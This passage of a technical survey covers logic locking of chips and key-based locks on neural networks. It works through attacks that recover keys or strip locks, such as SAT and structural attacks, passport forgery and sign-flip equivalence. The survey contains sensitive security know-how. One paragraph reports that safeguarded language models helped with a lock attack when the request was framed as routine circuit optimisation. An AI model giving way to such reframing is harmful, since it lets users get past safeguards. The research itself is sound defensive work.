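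The bound shows that the answers contain enough information to determine a nearly correct key, but not that anyone can compute that key in a reasonable time. For example, a few pairs of plain and encrypted text normally determine the key of a modern cipher, yet nobody knows a practical way to compute it from them. The error rate also applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's queries, so a key that is right on 95% of random inputs could fail more often on the inputs a product receives.

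Real locks often break after far fewer queries than the bound suggests. For 24 key bits, a 1% chance of failure and 5% error, the formula gives 425 queries. Thornton locked the same adder with 24 key gates placed to interfere with one another as much as possible, and eight random queries eliminated all but one key. When the gates were placed randomly, the number of remaining keys never fell below 8,192. These keys all made the circuit behave identically, so 13 of the 24 bits added no protection. Thornton also examined 70 circuits from Trust-Hub, a public collection of locked designs. In every circuit, the number of keys left after the queries, measured in bits, was smaller than the advertised key length.

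Liu and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off with Strong Anti-SAT, which concentrates the errors on a few critical inputs that matter most to the application. Every wrong key fails on at least one of them, while the average error rate over all inputs stays tiny. If the solver picks inputs at random, the expected number of queries is (2ⁿ + *m*)/2 for *n* input bits and *m* critical inputs. But an attacker who can guess the critical inputs needs only *m* queries, because together they expose every wrong key. Since the designer chooses inputs that are important in normal use, an attacker could reasonably look for them by recording what a working chip processes.

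### Reading the key from the structure

All these calculations treat the chip as a black box, but a foundry also has the netlist. Early structural attacks inferred each key bit from the gates around its key gate. SAIL, the attack on resynthesised XOR locks, encodes the types and connections of these gates as a list of numbers. One neural network predicts whether synthesis altered that neighbourhood, and the attack then restores the likely original and reads the bit. SnapShot skips the restoration and predicts the bit directly with a convolutional network, normally used for images. GNNUnlock (2021) targets Anti-SAT and SFLL. It uses a graph neural network, in which each node's representation draws on its neighbours, to label every gate as part of the lock or the original design, and the attacker then deletes the lock.

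In *Hide & Seek*, Patnaik, Limaye and Sinanoglu (2022) recovered keys from 14 locks whose designers had proved that query-based attacks would take exponential time. No earlier attack had recovered the keys to nine of them. SFLL-rem, one of the other five, had withstood attackers in a worldwide competition before researchers broke it.

The attack on locks with a secret pattern built into the circuit, such as SARLock and SFLL, used ordinary chip-testing software. These circuits contain a wire that carries 1 only when the input matches the secret pattern. To test whether that wire is stuck at 0, the software must find an input that sets it to 1, and that input is the secret. In one example, the designer had altered a small circuit for the pattern 1001. The attack listed the wires that depended on enough of the relevant inputs and affected the right output, then used the software to generate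 test patterns for them. The test pattern for one of these wires was 1001. Chip makers need to test every wire for faults, so a designer cannot simply make this wire untestable.

Anti-SAT and its relatives have no such pattern, but their two halves mirror each other. The attack pairs the key bits that are combined with the same input bit, notes whether each enters an XOR or an XNOR gate, and counts the inversions after that gate. This shows whether the two bits should be equal or different, and any key that meets this condition for every pair works.

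Patnaik and colleagues tested 30,000 locked circuits and recovered a working key for every one. The largest had 237,962 gates, and the slowest average time was 1,459 seconds. The attack recovered 94.5% of the key bits on average from the circuit's structure alone. In the 128-bit locks for which they report the number of missing bits, it was at most nine, and the SAT attack found those bits with no more than 512 queries. Using different commercial synthesis tools and settings changed how often the attack needed an oracle, but never stopped the attack. With ABC, an academic synthesis tool, the attack found the whole key without an oracle for most of the locks.

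Patnaik and colleagues found no mistakes in the security proofs, but the proofs covered an attacker who only queries a working chip, and the real attacker also has the design. They found a few secret patterns that blended into the surrounding logic. In one case, the structure revealed only 35 of 64 key bits. A designer might search for such patterns, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

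### INSIGHT and the locks used in industry

In *INSIGHT*, Mankali, Sinanoglu and Patnaik (2024) tested seven locks meant to defeat machine-learning attacks. Synopsys, a major supplier of chip-design software, had built two of them, TRLL and TRLL+, into its TestMAX tool. These two insert XOR and XNOR gates in a way that removes the link between gate type and key bit. OMLA, an earlier graph-based attack, guessed their key bits with about 50% accuracy, no better than chance.

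Mankali and colleagues first built a similar attack, which also failed. Using a program that identifies which gates and features influence a network's predictions, they then noticed that identical surroundings appeared in the training data with both key values. An XOR gate with key bit 1 inverts its signal, and so does an XNOR gate with key bit 0. The surroundings therefore indicate whether the original circuit had an inverter at that point, but not the key bit. The team retrained the network to predict "inverter" or "no inverter", and worked out the bit from that prediction and the visible gate type. Accuracy on TRLL rose from about 50% to above 99%.

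INSIGHT correctly predicted, on average, 98.8% of the TRLL key bits and 98.6% of the TRLL+ key bits without an oracle on four larger designs locked with TestMAX, including a Google processor and a satellite-navigation circuit. Accuracy was lower on the general benchmarks after synthesis software had optimised them further, at about 80% for TRLL and 75% for TRLL+.

Not all of these percentages are high enough to unlock a chip. At 98.8% of 128 bits, one or two bits are wrong, and an attacker with an oracle could correct them by trying about 8,000 combinations. At 80%, about 26 bits are wrong, and there are roughly 10²⁷ possible sets of wrong bits, so the attacker would need the SAT attack or some other help to finish. Error-tolerant applications need fewer correct bits, however. In one test, INSIGHT recovered 15 of the 16 key bits in an image-blurring circuit, and the output looked similar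 to the correct image.

Designers introduced locks based on multiplexers, which use a key bit to choose between two wires, partly because the gate type reveals nothing about the key. But MuxLink, another graph-based attack, predicts which of the two connections looks more natural. In the tests reported in *HyLock*, it correctly predicted an average of 112 out of 128 key bits in a leading multiplexer lock. HyLock randomly changes the circuit's structure while preserving its function, which reduced the average to 90, compared with 64 for guessing.

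### The case for the defenders

A lock is much easier to design if the attacker has no oracle. Some chips never go on general sale, and Mankali and colleagues add that a foundry receives the plans before any activated chip exists. Designers can also protect the scan chain, the wiring used to test the chip. One defence, DisORC, corrupts the chip's outputs when it detects an attack through this wiring. Without trustworthy answers, neither the SAT attack nor the query bound applies, so the designer can use a lock with high corruption. The circuit's structure must then hide the key completely, and INSIGHT succeeded by exploiting that structure. For a product on general sale, the defence also depends on nobody getting past the scan protection.

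Another approach keeps corruption high but makes the attacker's formulas too hard to solve. The query bound allows this because it doesn't cover computing time. Full-Lock takes this approach, using a routing network of key-controlled switches. But difficulty for one solver is weak evidence of security, because attackers can rewrite the problem. Researchers found two changes to how the formula described the switches that cut the time for some attacks on Full-Lock from more than 15 days to seconds. They then designed a modified network that resisted both.

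Ciphers offer a firmer basis because cryptographers have studied them for decades. But Liu and colleagues judge that adding blocks of AES, a standard cipher, takes too much chip area for most circuits. Also, if a cipher only scrambles the key before it reaches ordinary key gates, an attacker can ignore the cipher and solve for the scrambled bits. The hard computation therefore has to be part of how the circuit processes its inputs, and the attacker must be unable to remove it.

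Much recent work follows this direction. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) combines locking with small block ciphers to use less hardware. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) studies locks that replace a fixed key with a changing stream of key bits from a cipher. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) uses computation on encrypted data, partly because a conventional lock exposes the entire design if its key leaks.

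### What formal security can promise

Patnaik and colleagues use two formal definitions of security, which make clear which attacker a proof covers. A lock has algorithmic security α if an attacker who makes *q* queries can reconstruct the circuit with probability at most *q*/2^α. It has structural security β if an attacker who studies the netlist can recover the secret with probability at most 1/β. SARLock with 128 key bits has very high algorithmic security, but an attack that always recovers the secret from the netlist leaves its structural security β at 1.

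*Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) noted that attackers needed few observations even for 128-bit keys, and paired a new attack with a defence that it presents as provably secure. In 2019, Kaveh Shamsi, David Pan and Yier Jin used learning theory to show that, for large classes of circuits, no lock can force an attacker with an oracle to spend exponential effort on an approximate copy. They also showed that a designer can still protect against exact recovery with reasonable overhead, but this protection is of little use when an approximate copy of the product is good enough.

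No comparable theorem shows that every lock fails against an attacker without an oracle. In principle, a designer could make a fully programmable circuit and supply the whole function as the key, so that the netlist revealed little beyond the circuit's size. Programmable chips already work somewhat like this, but they are larger and slower than dedicated ones, so designers usually make only the most sensitive parts programmable. Even these parts are not safe from an attacker with an oracle. FuncTeller, an attack described by Mankali and colleagues, approximately reconstructed such parts from queries.

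Testing a new lock now takes less work. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) describes LockForge, a group of AI agents that reads papers on locking schemes and writes working implementations. Another system, Hector, checks that a locked circuit still computes correctly, runs SAT attacks against it, and uses the results to improve the lock. Language models can also help attackers. Knechtel and colleagues report that models with safeguards would assist an attack on a lock when the request described the attack as routine circuit optimisation.

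## Keys built in during training: images, passports and sign flips

A circuit designer locks a finished design, but the owner of a neural network can set the key before training and let the weights adapt to it. Li and colleagues argue for doing so because, if a scheme only scrambles a network's inputs, outputs or filters and training ignores the key, a user can remove the scrambling and copy what is left. Once the weights have adapted to the key, removing the lock leaves a network that doesn't work. The protection depends on how much the attacker then has to reconstruct, which in some designs is very little.

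An early lock of this kind used a second network, trained alongside the classifier, to add a secret perturbation to each input image. AprilPyone and Kiya (2021), in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps*, rebuilt it for comparison with their own work. On CIFAR-10, the locked classifier's accuracy was 92.89% with the perturbation and 14.21% without, while an unprotected network reached 95.45%. The lock reduced accuracy by about 2.5 points and required training an extra network.

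### Scrambled images

A fixed scrambling of the pixels can replace the second network. In *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) scrambled every training image with a secret key and trained an ordinary network on the results. A licensed user scrambles each new image in the same way before classifying it. The idea came from a defence against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier.

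*A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2021), a longer paper by the same two researchers (the first author's names appear in either order), defines three transformations. Each one cuts the image into square blocks *M* pixels wide and transforms every block in the same way with the same key. A colour pixel has three values, so a block holds 3*M*² values (12 for *M* = 2 and 48 for *M* = 4).

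Pixel shuffling uses a permutation α as its key and moves the value at position *k* in the block to position α*ₖ*. The negative/positive transformation uses one key bit for each position and replaces the value *x* with 255 − *x* wherever the bit is 1, as in a photographic negative. The last transformation, FFX, also uses one key bit for each position and, wherever the bit is 1, encrypts the value with a cipher that turns a number from 0 to 255 into one from 0 to 999. It then rescales the whole image.

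For a grey block with the values 10, 200, 30 and 90, shuffling with the key (3, 1, 4, 2) gives 200, 90, 10, 30. The negative/positive key 0110 gives 10, 55, 225, 90. Before the rescaling, FFX with the same key leaves 10 and 90 unchanged and replaces 200 and 30 with three-digit numbers that depend on a password. MaungMaung and Kiya note that the password can be arbitrary, because only the positions of the encrypted values matter.

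A network can learn from such images because the blocks stay in place, which preserves the coarse picture, and the scrambling never changes, so fine detail is always distorted in the same way. Larger blocks destroy more detail, which lowers accuracy even with the right key, but they also allow many more keys. Shuffling allows 12! keys for *M* = 2, or about 479 million, and 48! for *M* = 4, or about 10⁶¹. The other two transformations allow only 2¹² = 4,096 keys for *M* = 2, so an attacker with a few labelled images could try them all.

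### Scrambled feature maps

In their feature-map paper, AprilPyone and Kiya moved the shuffling inside the network to get more keys without larger blocks. A feature map is the output of a convolutional layer, a grid of values with one channel for each of the layer's filters. An image has three channels, whereas the feature maps of an 18-layer ResNet have 64 to 512. A two-by-two block therefore holds 256 to 2,048 values, and the key shuffles them across channels as well as positions. The owner trains the network with this shuffling in place.

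The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10% and the unprotected network 95.45%. The wrong-key figures are averages over 100 random keys, and "no key" means the attacker skips the transformation.

| What the key changes | Possible keys | Right key | Wrong key | No key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, shuffling, *M* = 2 | 12! | 94.76% | 36.55% | 31.43% |
| Image, negative/positive, *M* = 2 | 2¹² | 95.32% | 19.40% | 13.91% |
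| Image, FFX, *M* = 2 | 2¹² | 93.80% | 14.67% | 38.84% |
| Image, shuffling, *M* = 4 | 48! | 92.58% | 20.15% | 27.77% |
| Image, negative/positive, *M* = 4 | 2⁴⁸ | 93.41% | 12.50% | 12.17% |
| Image, FFX, *M* = 4 | 2⁴⁸ | 92.29% | 18.45% | 37.06% |
| Feature map after first convolution | 256! | 94.83% | 10.74% | 9.94% |
| Feature map after layer group 1 | 256! | 95.38% | 9.64% | 10.08% |
| Feature map after layer group 2 | 512! | 95.16% | 10.64% | 6.55% |
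| Feature map after layer group 3 | 1024! | 95.39% | 10.16% | 10.22% |
| Feature map after layer group 4 | 2048! | 95.21% | 11.36% | 1.30% |

With FFX, an attacker does much better with no key than with a random one. This is probably because FFX turns about half the positions in each block into noise, which the network learns to ignore, while the other half of a plain image still shows the picture. Testing only random keys would not have revealed this. The feature-map locks have no such gap. They lower accuracy by at most 0.6 points with the right key, and with wrong keys the network does no better than guessing.

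### Climbing towards the key

AprilPyone and Kiya also attacked their own locks. The attacker has the locked weights and some labelled images, but no oracle. He starts with a random permutation, swaps two of its entries and measures the accuracy on his images. If the accuracy falls, he undoes the swap. He repeats this for every pair of entries, which takes 1,128 trials for a block of 48 values and about 2.1 million for a block of 2,048.

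This search reached 89.30% against the lock on the feature map after group 4, which has the most possible keys of any lock in the table, a number with 5,895 digits. It reached 50.13% against the lock after group 3 and between 16% and 24% at the three earlier positions. Among the image locks with *M* = 4, it reached 80.97% against FFX, 37.44% against negative/positive and 25.66% against shuffling.

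The search works because a partly correct key restores some of the accuracy, so an attacker can use accuracy to check whether each swap was an improvement. A good cipher prevents this because a key with one wrong bit produces garbage, even though it is almost correct. The lock after group 4 is probably the easiest to break this way because only an averaging step and one linear layer follow it. The scores are then weighted sums of the shuffled values, so a correct swap helps even if the rest of the key is wrong. A mistake in an early layer passes through many nonlinear steps, which obscure the effect of any single swap.

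The attack was weaker than it needed to be against two of the image locks, negative/positive and FFX. Their keys are strings of bits, and the attack searches by swapping two bits at a time, which never changes the number of 1s. A random 48-bit starting key has only about an 8% chance of containing the right number of 1s, so most runs could not have reached the true key. Flipping single bits would remove this obstacle, so the figures of 37.44% and 80.97% are better read as a minimum for what an attacker can achieve.

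AprilPyone and Kiya defend the locks with two arguments. First, an attacker doesn't know how accurate the model would be with the right key, so he can't tell whether he has found it. However, an attacker who only wants a working classifier doesn't need to know. Second, an attacker can't tell from the weights which feature map the key shuffles, although they gave their attacker this information as a worst case. Hiding it adds only about four bits to the secret for a ResNet with 18 layers, because there are only about 18 places to look.

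The device that applies the key must also hide the scrambled values. If an attacker can feed a licensed device an image containing a block of 48 different values and read the scrambled image from memory, he can recover the whole shuffling key by comparing the two blocks. A secure chip that scrambles the image and passes the result to an ordinary processor would therefore not protect the key.

Other designs also supply the key with the input. Attackers normally plant backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger, in other people's models. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) use one as a lock. Their "Authority Backdoor" lets a network work normally only when the trigger is present, and the trigger can be a hardware fingerprint. Shi and colleagues also list locks that make image generators usable only with authorisation.

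### Passport layers

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, developed a key lock to fix a weakness in watermarks. They had found that a thief can forge a second watermark in a model that already has one, then claim to own the model, which they call an ambiguity attack. Forging a 256-bit watermark took them about 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the time needed to train the model, and required no training data. This was easy because the model's accuracy doesn't depend on the watermark, so a forger can search for a new one without changing the weights. They therefore made accuracy depend on a secret, which they named a passport.

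The passport acts on the network's normalization layers. A normalization layer usually follows a convolution. It brings each channel's values into a standard range, multiplies them by a scale γ and adds a shift β. An ordinary network learns γ and β in training and stores them with the other weights. A passport layer calculates them from the convolution's own weights *W* and two secret inputs, *P*ᵧ and *P*ᵦ:

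γ = Avg(*W* ∗ *P*ᵧ), β = Avg(*W* ∗ *P*ᵦ)

output = γ (*W* ∗ *X*) + β

Here *X* is the layer's normal input, ∗ is convolution, and Avg takes the mean over all positions. The last formula leaves out the step that standardises the range.

Suppose a filter has the weights 2 and −1 for two input channels, and the passport contains the pairs (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) at two positions. The filter gives 1.5 and −1 at those positions, so γ, their average, is 0.25. A forged passport with the pairs (0, 1) and (0.5, 1) gives −1 and 0, so γ is −0.5. The forgery doubles the size of the channel's output and reverses its sign.

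Fan and colleagues made their passports from pictures. They ran 20 images through a trained network, collected the feature maps at each layer and picked one at random for each passport layer. During training the passport stays fixed, and the weights change until they both do their normal work and produce good values of γ and β. An extra penalty pushes the sign of each scale towards a bit that the owner has chosen:

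Σ max(γ₀ − γᵢ*b*ᵢ, 0), with each *b*ᵢ equal to +1 or −1.

The penalty is zero once every γᵢ has the chosen sign and a size of at least γ₀ (set to 0.1). Each sign stores one bit, so a layer with 256 channels can hold 256 bits, enough for a short text that names the owner.

The passport paper describes three ways to use passports, and only one locks the network. In that version, customers receive the passport with the model and need it for every prediction, which makes the network about 10% slower. In the other two, the customer's copy runs without a passport, and the owner uses the passport only to prove ownership.

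With the right passport, the locked version of AlexNet, a small image classifier, scored 90.91% on CIFAR-10, against 91.12% for the ordinary version. Random passports gave about 10%. Fan and colleagues then assumed a much stronger attacker, who had the entire training set and searched for new scales and shifts while leaving the published weights unchanged. This attacker reached at most 84% on AlexNet and 70% on an 18-layer ResNet. Fan and colleagues attributed this to the signs of the scales. A scale rarely crossed zero during training, so an attacker who started with the wrong sign tended to keep it. The team had no proof of this, but had seen no exception in their experiments.

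Accuracy again falls gradually as more of the key is wrong. In one test, the signs encoded the text "this is an example signature". The network still had more than 82% accuracy when several letters were wrong, and only a completely wrong text reduced it to 11.44%.

The passport is also a much smaller secret than it looks. It consists of whole feature maps, but it affects the network only through γ and β, which are constant after training. The AlexNet had passports in three layers with 896 channels in all, so the passports contribute only 1,792 numbers, in a network of about 2.5 million weights. A dishonest customer can calculate those numbers once, save them in ordinary normalization layers and give away a copy that needs no passport.

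### Forging a passport

An attacker who has never been a customer can try to learn those numbers from data. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* that this takes far less data than earlier tests had suggested. They first found that an attacker doesn't need the owner's passport, because many others work about as well. They took a ResNet with a single passport layer of 64 channels, gave the scales random signs and retrained with the full training set. The accuracy came back close to the original 94.70%, although only about 60% of the final signs matched the owner's.

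With little data, the difficulty is getting the scales to change sign. Their solution is to put a small network between the scales that the attacker trains and the scales that the model uses. The stronger of two versions takes all the scales of a layer together:

γ″ = γ + *W*₂ᵀ · LeakyReLU(*W*₁ᵀγ + *b*₁) + *b*₂

LeakyReLU is a form of ReLU that lets a small part of each negative value through. The hidden layer has one-eighth as many neurons as channels.

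1. Find the passport layers, which are easy to spot because their scales and shifts are missing.
2. Put an ordinary normalization layer in each place, with every scale set to 1 and every shift to 0, and insert the small network after the scales.
3. Run the attacker's labelled images through the model, and adjust γ, β and the small network to reduce the errors. The published weights stay as they are.
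4. Save the final γ″ and β.

The inserted block's only input is γ, so its output doesn't depend on the image and is a fixed list of numbers once training ends. The attacker can then save the list and discard the block. The block changes how training proceeds, because one adjustment inside it can move many scales at once and change the sign of some, but it doesn't enable the model to compute anything new.

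The inserted block works much better than adjusting the scales and shifts directly when data are scarce. A ResNet with ten passport layers, trained on CIFAR-100, had an original accuracy of 75.05%. With 1,000 training images (2% of the total), direct adjustment reached 53.91% and the inserted block reached 70.12%. With 5,000 images, they reached 70.73% and 73.26%.

Chen and colleagues summarise the attack as losing less than 2% of accuracy while using less than 10% of the training data, but their detailed results are a little less favourable. With 10% of CIFAR-10, 11 of the 15 networks they attacked lost less than two points, and the worst, a ResNet with 18 passport layers, lost 2.7. On Caltech-256, a harder set of photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet with ten passport layers dropped from 55.43% to 47.85%. Another test was closer to a real theft, because the attacker's images came from the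 same source as the owner's but did not overlap with them. With 4,000 such images, the model reached 90.07% accuracy, compared with 93.12% originally.

An attacker who only wants to pirate the model needs just the new scales and shifts. To claim ownership as well, he needs a passport that produces them. Finding one should be easy, because γ is an average of *W* ∗ *P*ᵧ, so each channel gives one linear equation, and the passport normally has far more unknown values than there are equations. On AlexNet with five passport layers, about 80% of the forged signs differed from the real ones, enough to support a rival claim, and accuracy fell only from 88.88% to 88.20%.

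Chen and colleagues suggest hiding the passport layers at places chosen by a secret key, or tying the passport to the values passing through the network instead of to its weights. Hiding the layers would stop an attacker from easily locating them as a first step, but the attacker could still add trainable scales to every layer.

### Sign flips in HPNN

HPNN, the scheme that Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the signs alone. Each locked neuron has a key bit *K*, and its pre-activation value is

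*z* = (−1)ᴷ (*w* · *x* + *b*),

where *w* is the neuron's list of weights, *x* its inputs and *b* its bias. A key bit of 1 reverses the sign of the weighted sum, and a key bit of 0 leaves it alone.

The owner chooses the key first and keeps it fixed throughout training. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) describes the training method as key-dependent backpropagation. Backpropagation works backwards from the last layer to find how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Write δ for the rate at which the error changes with *z*, and η for the size of the training step. By the chain rule, the sign in the formula for *z* carries over into each update:

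*w* ← *w* − η (−1)ᴷ δ *x*

*b* ← *b* − η (−1)ᴷ δ

The signal that the neuron sends back to the previous layer, (−1)ᴷ δ *w*, also contains the sign. Training therefore produces weights that suit this key. The owner stores the key in the accelerator, the chip that runs the network.

According to Li and colleagues, HPNN locks only a small subset of the neurons in the hidden layers, and the flipping units can be part of the model or of the accelerator. An accelerator has far fewer arithmetic units than a large network has neurons, so it uses each unit for many neurons. If a designer wires a key bit to a unit, all the locked neurons that the unit computes share that bit. Such a lock could flip thousands of neurons with a few hundred secret bits, but only the independent bits add to its security.

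Without the key, Chakraborty and colleagues' models lost between 73.22 and 80.17 points of accuracy, depending on the architecture and dataset. These losses are severe, since a ten-class model that scores 90% is down to guessing once it loses 80 points. The design doesn't guarantee such losses, though. Li and colleagues' ResNet with 196 locked neurons lost almost no accuracy with wrong keys. An 18-layer ResNet has 3,904 channels in its main convolutional layers, so even if each locked neuron stood for a whole channel, the lock covered only about 5% of them.

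According to the original paper, HPNN also resisted fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues mention a later attack that used a genetic algorithm and achieved only low accuracy. Both attacks try to improve the locked model by trial and error, and neither uses the simple form of the lock.

### A sign flip is a negated row

An example network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output, *y* = *a*₁ + 2*a*₂, where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the outputs of the hidden neurons. Its published weights are as follows.

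| Neuron | Weights | Bias | Key bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −1, −3 | 1 | 1 |

If both inputs are 1, the weighted sums are 1.5 and −3. The licensed device negates the second, so the hidden neurons output 1.5 and 3, and *y* = 1.5 + 2 · 3 = 7.5. Without the key, the second neuron outputs 0, so *y* = 1.5.

An attacker can get the right answer on an ordinary computer by changing the second row of the table. He replaces the weights −1 and −3 with 1 and 3, and the bias 1 with −1. The second sum is then 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, and *y* is 7.5 again. The two networks agree on every input, because

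−(*w* · *x* + *b*) = (−*w*) · *x* + (−*b*).

The same holds for a whole layer. If *W* is the matrix with one row of weights for each neuron, the key amounts to a list of signs, one for each row. Li and colleagues accordingly call (−1)ᴷ the row sign. Two locked neurons allow four combinations of signs, and for the input above they give four different outputs:

| Sign of row 1 | Sign of row 2 | Output *y* |
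|---|---|---|
| + | + | 1.5 |
| + | − | 7.5 |
| − | + | 0 |
| − | − | 6 |

The attacker can build all four of these networks from the published file, and one of them is the owner's. He has the magnitude of every weight and knows which weights within a row have the same sign. He lacks exactly one bit for each independently keyed neuron. For example, a filter in the last convolutional layer of Fan and colleagues' AlexNet has 2,304 weights. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the weights and bias take up 73,760 bits, and a sign flip on that filter would hide one additional bit.

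In a convolutional layer, one filter produces the values at every position of a feature map. If all positions share a key bit, the attacker can reproduce the sign flip by negating the filter and its bias. If a normalization layer comes between the convolution and the flip, the attacker negates that layer's scale and shift instead. If different positions have different bits, no single filter can reproduce the flips, but the attacker can multiply the feature map by a grid of +1s and −1s, which again has one unknown bit for each independent key bit.

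The equivalence also shows what key-dependent training achieves. Let *v* = (−1)ᴷ*w* be the weights that the neuron effectively uses. Multiplying both sides of the training rule by (−1)ᴷ makes the two signs cancel:

*v* ← *v* − η δ *x*

This is the ordinary rule for a network with no lock. Take a neuron with *K* = 1, published weights −2 and 1, δ = 1, η = 0.1 and both inputs equal to 1. The update gives −1.9 and 1.1. An ordinary neuron with weights 2 and −1 would move to 1.9 and −1.1, the same numbers with opposite signs. This correspondence holds at every step, so HPNN loses no accuracy with the right key, and the key changes only the signs of the weights in the locked rows.

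It may be possible to infer some of those signs from the published parameters. Initial weights are usually random and as often positive as negative, so at the start of training they give no information about the key. But training can favour one sign. Fan and colleagues observed that the shifts in an ordinary trained AlexNet were mainly negative. If a locked network has the same tendency, a positive published bias suggests that the key bit is 1. Circuits whose XOR and XNOR gates give away their key bits have a similar flaw, although the type of a gate is much stronger evidence than a tendency among biases.

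Designers still use sign flips. *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) applies them to networks whose neurons output only +1 or −1. These networks run inside memory chips that also do the arithmetic. A PUF supplies the key bits, and the chip multiplies each neuron's output by (−1)ᴿ, where *R* is that neuron's key bit. The flip can come after the activation function in such a network because the function outputs only the sign of the neuron's sum, and negating a nonzero sum negates its sign.

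An attacker cannot simply remove HPNN's lock, as Li and colleagues point out, because without the flips some of the network's rows have the wrong signs. But the attacker only has to find those signs, and the group's 2024 attack recovers them from an unlocked device's outputs. The owner can also get this protection without training with the key, by taking a trained network, drawing a random bit for each neuron he wants to lock, and negating the rows whose bit is 1.

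## Locks added to weights that are already trained

Building the key into training is expensive when an owner has many customers. *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation* (Goldstein, Patil and colleagues, 2021) points out that an owner who gives every customer a unique key must retrain the model from scratch for each one. *CoreLocker* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which presents a lock that needs no retraining, cites an estimate of $4.6 million for one training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. At that price, a thousand separately keyed copies would cost $4.6 billion. A single shared key avoids the expense, but then anyone who extracts it from one device can unlock every copy.

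HPNN doesn't strictly need the retraining, but passports, scrambled images and some newer locks do. *EdgePro* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) picks random neurons in each layer and replaces their outputs with secret constants whenever an authorised user runs the model. Training uses correctly labelled examples with the constants in place and deliberately mislabelled ones without them. The authorised model loses less than 1% of its accuracy, but changing the secrets requires another training run. As with passports, a dishonest customer who learns the constants can save them permanently, here by adding them to the next layer's biases.

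### Encrypting every weight

Deep-Lock works on any finished network. It replaces each weight byte *w* with

*c* = Sbox[*w* ⊕ *k*],

where *k* is a key byte and Sbox is a public table from the AES cipher that turns each of the 256 possible bytes into a different one. The licensed device reverses the steps for every query. The key bytes come from the AES key schedule, a procedure that stretches a master key of 128 to 256 bits into a longer sequence. A TPM (trusted platform module), a small security chip, holds the master key. The same group used S-boxes again in a later lock, which Alam, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *NN-Lock*, describe as lightweight.

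The network in Alam and Mukhopadhyay's tests did no better than guessing when given wrong keys. An error in the master key spreads through the key bytes derived from it, so a nearly correct key doesn't produce a nearly correct model. This should stop the gradual search that worked against some of the scrambled feature maps.

However, the formula has a weakness that Alam and Mukhopadhyay did not test. It follows from the published algorithm. Anyone can invert the table, so an attacker who knows one weight byte and sees its locked value can calculate the key byte:

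*k* = InvSbox[*c*] ⊕ *w*.

Suppose the weight byte is 65 and the key byte is 18. Their XOR is 83, and the table turns 83 into 237. The attacker looks up 237 in the inverse table, gets 83, and XORs it with 65 to recover the key byte, 18. The table therefore adds no secrecy, and the lock is only as strong as the sequence of key bytes.

A single key byte unlocks a single weight byte, but the attacker can do much more if he can run the key schedule backwards. For 128-bit keys, the AES schedule produces four-byte words by the rule

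*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₄ ⊕ *f*ᵢ(*W*ᵢ₋₁),

where each *f*ᵢ is a public function. Rearranging gives *W*ᵢ₋₄ = *W*ᵢ ⊕ *f*ᵢ(*W*ᵢ₋₁), so four consecutive words determine the word before them, and the attacker can continue back to the master key. He needs 16 consecutive key bytes. If the lock takes its key bytes from the schedule in order and the weights are 32-bit numbers, then four neighbouring weights give away the entire model.

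An attacker can learn four weights if the owner started from a public model and left some layers unchanged, or pruned the network so that many weights are exactly zero. Reading a fragment of memory during a query would also be enough. Even knowing the weights' rough size helps, because the first byte of a 32-bit floating-point number holds its sign and most of its exponent. For weights between about 0.002 and 2 in size, that byte takes only ten of the 256 possible values, which leaves about ten candidates for the corresponding key byte. A designer could fix the problem by generating the key bytes with the full AES cipher, because knowing some of its output doesn't help anyone predict the rest.

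### Swapping filters, rows and columns

Goldstein and colleagues lock convolutional networks by moving weights without changing their values. Their lock swaps pairs of filters within a layer, or pairs of rows or columns within a filter. Swapping filters changes the next layer's result because that layer's weights are matched to one order of channels. Suppose two filters output 3 and 1, and the next layer multiplies the first value by 2 and the second by −1. The correct sum is 2 · 3 − 1 = 5, but after a swap it is 2 · 1 − 3 = −1.

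Each key bit controls one pair in every layer, and a 1 means that the owner has swapped the pair. The list of pairs can be public. A new customer needs only a new random key and new swaps, with no training. Goldstein and colleagues propose undoing the swaps in the neural processing unit (NPU), the part of a phone's chip that runs networks. An NPU already unpacks and reorders weights as they arrive from memory, so it could swap the pairs back in the same step. They simulated this in software and did not measure the delay on a real chip.

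The lock was tested on three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the locked models lost.

| Swaps | AlexNet | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 filters | 21.68 | 16.96 | 61.64 |
| 20 filters and 108 rows | 17.73 | 31.47 | 35.38 |

Swapping only rows or columns lowered accuracy by at most 2 points with keys of up to 64 bits, and by up to 10 points with 128-bit keys. Most of these losses are too small to lock a model effectively. An unlocked ResNet18 scores about 70% on ImageNet, and one with 32 filter swaps still classifies more than half of the images correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

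Part of the weakness is deliberate. Goldstein and colleagues wanted thieves not to notice the lock, so they also measured how far it changes the number of images the model assigns to each class. Their measure is

√(Σ (*n*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)²) / *N*,

where *n*ᵢ is the proper count for class *i*, *m*ᵢ the locked model's count and *N* the number of images. If a model should divide 100 images evenly between two classes but divides them 70 to 30, the result is 28%. On AlexNet, filter swaps gave more than 22% even with the shortest key, while row and column swaps stayed below 1.7%. The mixed version in the table is a compromise between hiding the lock and reducing accuracy. It makes little sense against an attacker who knows that the model is locked, which is the usual assumption.

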